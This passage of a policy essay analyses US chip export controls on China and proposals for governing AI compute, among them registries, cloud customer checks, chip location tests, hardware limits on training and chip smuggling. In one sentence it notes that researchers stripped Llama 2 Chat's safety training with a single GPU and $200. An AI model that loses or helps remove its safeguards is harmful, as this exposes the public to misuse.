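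One reply is that China was already trying to become independent. Khan and Flynn noted in 2020 that the Communist Party wanted to do so by 2030. Another is that a data center full of Nvidia processors can run for years after a cutoff, so each year of sales adds to the stock that China could fall back on. A government that waits to cut off sales also has to be willing to do it eventually, and continued sales make a company powerful and give it a reason to prevent the cutoff. Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against a 2025 bill to restrict its exports, which Congress then dropped.

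Much of this disagreement depends on how well the tool controls work. If Chinese fabs can expand freely, banning Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers and money to improve. If the fabs can't get enough tools or memory, Huawei can't fill the extra orders, and the ban mainly leaves China with less computing power. Huawei's low yields and small output suggest that supply has limited it more than demand has so far, which favours the ban for now. That could change as Chinese production grows.

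In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made to comply with earlier rules, and in July it said it would allow sales again. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that bans hand the Chinese market to Huawei. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) credits him with almost single-handedly persuading Trump to go easy on enforcement.

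However, a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if Chinese companies buy them, and in 2025 China's regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has now stopped selling H200s there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

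Congress is moving toward denying China advanced chips, especially since a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips broke in November 2026. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

### Allies, toolmakers and the MATCH Act

Khan expected Japan to cooperate but was less sure about the Netherlands. If the Dutch refused, the fallback was for the United States and Japan to control other tools, such as those for etching and inspection. Khan preferred that every supplier country restrict its own products, partly because the Dutch would be more willing to give up sales if the Americans did too.

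An article in Time called the October 2022 rules "fundamentally unilateral". CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) describes the administration's choice between acting alone at once and taking longer to bring allies along. The administration acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. But the Dutch controls still let ASML sell China some older immersion machines and service many that it had already sold.

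The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, aims to close this gap. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would itself restrict their companies. The act would also restrict ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese fabs, which would wear out sooner without its engineers and spare parts. Khan had suggested in 2021 that controls on technical data could stop such repairs. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened the bill so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban.

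As of December 5, 2026, the act was not law. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on tracking exported chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law, but the final text was not yet public. Reiners notes that the White House would still have discretion over how strictly to apply the act.

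The Dutch and the European Union object to the bill. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise". Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Supporters reply that China cannot make advanced chips without these tools and will not be able to for years, so waiting for agreement wastes the time when controls work best.

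The United States can probably force ASML to comply because ASML's machines contain American parts, such as Cymer's light sources, but coercion gives European companies a reason to replace those parts. Khan warned about this in 2021, when some American toolmakers had already begun moving supply chains abroad in response to unilateral controls. Khan also cited US satellite controls, which had earlier led companies to shift operations to countries without them. Khan proposed applying controls jointly and giving affected companies research funding equal to their lost gross margin, and wanted extraterritorial rules used sparingly, for major security risks and partly as a bargaining tool.

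So far the losses have been bearable. ASML's sales rose from about €21 billion in 2022 to €28 billion in 2024. This growth supports Khan and Flynn less than it appears to, because Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines ahead of further controls and bought over a third of ASML's output in 2024. China's share of revenue has fallen to about 20 percent this year, while the AI boom has raised demand elsewhere. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk. 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026) cites JPMorgan's estimate of a 10 percent cut to ASML's 2028 revenue. ASML could survive that, though the Dutch could reasonably object to paying for an American policy.

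ASML also argues that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking, as 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. The company has an interest in saying so. But the premise that substitution is slow rested partly on where China had been spending its money, and controls changed that. Chinese fabs now have to buy domestic machines that they used to avoid. Controls can slow substitution by withholding parts and know-how, but they can also speed it up by guaranteeing Chinese toolmakers customers. The slowing effect still seems much larger for EUV, but it may not be for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms were already stronger.

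### Retaliation

The premise that losses are bearable covers only the companies that sell tools, and leaves out the harm China can do to everyone else by retaliating. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Carmakers soon ran short of these materials, including in Europe, which had not imposed the tariffs.

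In May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA that they needed licences to sell design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to resume rare-earth exports. Khan had treated design software as a backup option, partly because controls would hurt American vendors. The restriction lasted about six weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese designers could have coped for longer. But it shows that Washington was willing to trade away a control it had justified on security grounds when China used a chokepoint of its own.

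Khan acknowledged the risk of retaliation and thought the United States could reduce it by limiting controls to security and dropping trade barriers that served only economic competition. American tariffs added to trade barriers in 2025, so this advice has had no real test. The Netherlands would be an easier target for Chinese retaliation than the United States. Reiners expects Beijing would willingly make an example of it if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, and regulations that China issued in April 2026 allow countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside the country that passed them. A fair estimate of the MATCH Act's cost would have to include the risk of retaliation against the Netherlands as well as ASML's lost sales.

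### China's computing power and models

Khan and Flynn forecast that Chinese fabs would lose all production at 45 nm and below, but SMIC has expanded production at 14 and 7 nm. The forecast assumed controls that the allies never imposed. China kept buying immersion lithography machines for years, and ASML kept repairing them. The result is evidence against the premise that the suppliers would act together quickly, but it is weak evidence about what a full ban would have done.

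The clearest evidence that China is short of computing power comes from Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI notes that China has abundant energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

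Controls on tools and memory should produce a shortage of chips, and they probably explain much of China's shortage, but not all of it. SMIC was already five years behind in 2020, before most of the controls, and Nvidia would be ahead of Huawei without them. American companies have also spent enormous sums on data centers, so the gap between the largest American and Chinese sites would have grown even if China had faced no restrictions. Comparing two sites also does not measure either country's total capacity.

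China's models are much closer to the frontier than its data centers are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. By this measure, the controls have failed if their aim was to keep Chinese AI years behind.

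The measure has limits. American labs have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and they don't have to rely on Huawei. They have Nvidia chips bought before the bans or under the looser rules, as well as chips they rent abroad or smuggle in. Horinger is therefore better evidence about the controls on tools, while Kimi reflects everything Chinese companies can get.

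Raschka's comparison also includes Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which was about six months behind. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet its model trailed the Chinese one by three months, so access to chips isn't the only thing that determines how good a model is. A shortage may do more to limit how many experiments a Chinese lab can run and how many customers it can serve, which benchmark scores don't measure.

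## How supply concentration became a basis for governing AI compute

Khan's 2021 brief also contains a short proposal with a different purpose from the rest. It suggests that the United States and its allies monitor sales of the chips companies need to train cutting-edge AI. Sellers would report who bought the chips, which types they bought and how many. Governments could then restrict buyers who used the chips for military AI, or who developed AI so unsafely that competitors might neglect safety too. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, would have to vet their largest customers. Otherwise a Chinese firm could set up a shell company in the United States and rent the chips it was not allowed to buy.

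Under this proposal, a buyer could lose access to chips because of how it used them. This moves partway from limiting a rival toward overseeing a technology. The reporting would cover only sales to or within "countries of concern", so an American company could train a dangerous model without appearing in the records. Khan thought the United States could run the system alone through the foreign direct product rule, since every advanced fab uses American tools. Controlling chip designs instead would leave a gap, because Chinese firms could send their own designs to TSMC.

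### The general case for governing compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this kind of proposal into a general argument. They note that the most capable models take enormous amounts of compute to train, and that the amount used for notable systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also argue that governments can't rely on regulating finished models, because anyone who obtains a copy can run it on relatively few chips. Regulators therefore need to monitor training, and compute is the easiest input to monitor because data and algorithms are easy to copy and governments can't track researchers the way they track equipment.

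Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable because a large training cluster is hard to hide. For example, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, which they say strengthens the other three properties.

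Those three properties would exist even if supply were not concentrated. A 25-megawatt data center would be just as easy to detect if a hundred companies made AI chips, and a government could still order data centers on its own territory to refuse a customer. Concentration mainly gives a government reach beyond its borders. If nearly all AI chips come from a few firms, the governments with authority over those firms can learn where the chips go and set conditions on their use in countries where they have no other authority.

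Sastry and colleagues say compute can give governments three powers: visibility into who is developing AI, influence over the allocation of resources, and enforcement of rules. A government can exercise each of these at home without a chokepoint. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations at full speed, or about 39 days at a more realistic 30 percent of full speed. The order relied on ordinary authority over American companies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

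A government can likewise give its universities cheap compute or fine a domestic company for breaking safety rules, no matter who makes the chips. But Sastry and colleagues also discuss slowing AI progress worldwide, either by capping chip production or by having governments buy most of the leading chips and release them gradually. Those schemes would fail if a large producer did not take part.

### Deciding which countries get chips

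The broadest attempt to use control over chip supply to decide who could get AI compute was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners, for small shipments, and for approved companies building data centers abroad. Those companies had to meet security standards and stay within quotas. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026.

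Under an older requirement, exporters still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company therefore couldn't freely buy these chips for its own data center in Malaysia, but it could rent them in someone else's.

The US government has also kept using quotas. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of each product to half the number sold for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

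### Registries, customer checks and location tests

A chip registry would record every transfer of an AI chip, from the fab through packaging firms and resellers to the data center. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, so that auditors could compare the records with the chips on site. The registry would create by law the panopticon effect that the chip trade otherwise lacks. It would depend heavily on concentrated fabrication, because a fab outside the system could make chips that never enter the records. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build such a fab with close to state-of-the-art capability.

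Customer checks happen at the cloud provider. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses, and they can cut off access at once, which a chip seller can't do after delivery. Outside China, most of the data centers capable of training large models belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all under US jurisdiction. However, a regulator that received reports on every large training run would be an obvious target for spies.

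The United States extended these checks abroad in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The data centers must investigate who owns their customers. The American government can set conditions on the sale of Nvidia chips to a data center in Johor, even though it may have no direct authority over the data center itself. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House.

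Location verification relies on the chip itself. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip in Hong Kong can't answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away, in less than 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby unless someone has extracted the key. A slow reply is a reason to send an inspector.

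The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders want to include in the pending defence bill, could make such tests compulsory for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism for detecting diverted chips, but Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits instead of a location test. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. This is a sound criticism of audits, but it applies less to automatic location tests, which can run at any time.

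Chipmakers have opposed the bill. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking requirements were technically feasible.

### Limits on training

Governments could also agree to limit training itself. Sastry and colleagues describe two ways to build such a limit into hardware. Chips could communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, so that a buyer could run models but couldn't efficiently link thousands of chips to train a new one. Or the hardware could block a very large job until several parties, such as a regulator and an international body, had approved it with digital keys. American nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle.

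Both methods need the cooperation of every important chip designer. Sastry and colleagues call hardware enforcement "highly speculative", and a flaw in it could let an attacker disable data centers. An agreement could also rely on inspectors and records of what the chips had computed. This would require access to data centers but no redesigned chips. It is difficult to prove that a run stayed within the limit without revealing the developer's secrets or customers' data.

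### Smuggling and rented chips

The Megaspeed case shows how easily chips could escape the controls before any of these checks were in place. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips, which would use about 380 megawatts if they were H100s. It is unclear how many, if any, went to China.

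The Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. A new rule on remote access followed within days. It also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers' destinations, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country.

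Data centers on this scale are easy to see in satellite images, but the images don't show which chips are inside or who is renting them. The case therefore weakens the claim that compute is detectable, at least if officials rely on declarations by sellers and buyers. It is weaker evidence against registries or location tests, which nobody had required for these chips. A location test could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese customer was using a chip still in Malaysia, so governments would also need to check customers.

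### When training gets cheaper

Even perfect tracking would become less useful if dangerous models needed little compute. For 2024, Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at 30 percent of its peak speed and costs $5.60 an hour. On those assumptions, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million. They write "no less than $100 million", which matches the cost of a run a fifth of that size.

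Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result every year, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years, roughly the reported trend. After five years, the developer would need 1/32 as much compute, at a quarter of the price. The $520 million model would cost about $4 million, and a regulator that watched only the largest clusters would miss it.

Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will still need the most compute, because leading developers also use efficiency improvements to build better models. Regulators would see each new capability first in a few large companies, which would give society time to prepare defences. This argument is good if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but weaker for a capability that stays dangerous after it becomes common, such as designing a pathogen.

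The time to prepare may also be short, because downloadable models now closely follow the best closed ones. Some dangerous models may never need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took less than 10^23 operations to train. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can't reliably reach such cases and that governments need other policies for them.

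### Power over everyone else

Another objection is that compute governance would give a few governments and companies power over everyone else. A government that can turn off compute for unsafe AI can also turn it off for political opponents, and large companies might shape licensing rules to keep out smaller competitors. Sastry and colleagues propose legal safeguards, regular reviews and an exemption for ordinary computing. They estimate that data-center AI chips were less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to those chips could leave nearly all computer users unaffected. Requiring several parties to approve the largest training runs would prevent any one of them from acting alone, but it would also give each a veto over new technology.

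These safeguards do more for citizens of the regulating country than for people elsewhere. Under the November 2026 rule, an American company building a data center in Malaysia can receive advanced chips without the new licence if the seller reports the transaction, but a Malaysian competitor needs the licence. The rule also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Malaysians can submit comments on the rule, but they can't vote out the government that wrote it.

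Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving subsidised compute for poorer countries. That would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but the supplier countries would still decide who gets access.

### If China had its own supply chain

Suppose China eventually makes competitive AI chips in large numbers with its own machines, software and memory. The AI Futures Project's lithography forecasts suggest this might happen around 2040. A Malaysian cloud company then wants 50,000 chips for a developer that refuses safety tests. The United States blocks the sale, so the company buys from Huawei. The United States has lost the sale and can no longer see what the developer is doing.

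Now suppose that the United States, its allies and China have agreed to refuse such customers. The Malaysian company would then have no supplier. The two sides together have a chokepoint over everyone else, even though neither has one over the other. Supplier governance can therefore outlast the allies' monopoly, as long as suppliers remain few and cooperate.

| Instrument | Allies control supply | Two rival suppliers | Two suppliers agree |
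|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Covers nearly all AI chips | Each side tracks only its own chips | Covers nearly all, if each side can check the other |
| Customer checks abroad | Allies make them a condition of sale | Data centers can switch supplier | Data centers have no alternative supplier |
| Location tests | Allies can require them in exported chips | Buyers can choose chips without them | Both sides require them |
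| Training limits | Allies can impose them on many foreign developers | Each side can bind developers at home | Both sides bind their own developers and their customers |

The agreement would be harder to keep than a rule that one side imposes. Each side could win customers by quietly selling to those the other had refused, and each might suspect the other of running an unregistered fab. Both sides would need to inspect fabs and compare chip records with data centers' electricity use. Large data centers would still be detectable, which would help.

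The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union could not deny each other uranium, yet both backed the treaty, which restricted other countries much more than it restricted them. A similar agreement on compute might work, but it would strengthen the objection about concentrated power. Limits on the two sides' own AI training would be harder to agree on, since neither could force the other to accept them.

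Analysts disagree about whether export controls hasten the development of a separate Chinese supply chain. Sastry and colleagues cite Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security as one of those who think the controls came too early. They also report concern that Chinese advances, such as the 7 nm chip in Huawei's phones, are evidence that the controls are speeding up China's independence. In contrast, they cite Gregory Allen, who pointed out that China was pursuing independence long before the October 2022 rules.

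Allen is right about the motive, but restrictions can still make a country pursue a long-held goal faster. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its economic incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. SMIC made the 7 nm chip largely with foreign machines, so that chip doesn't settle the matter either.
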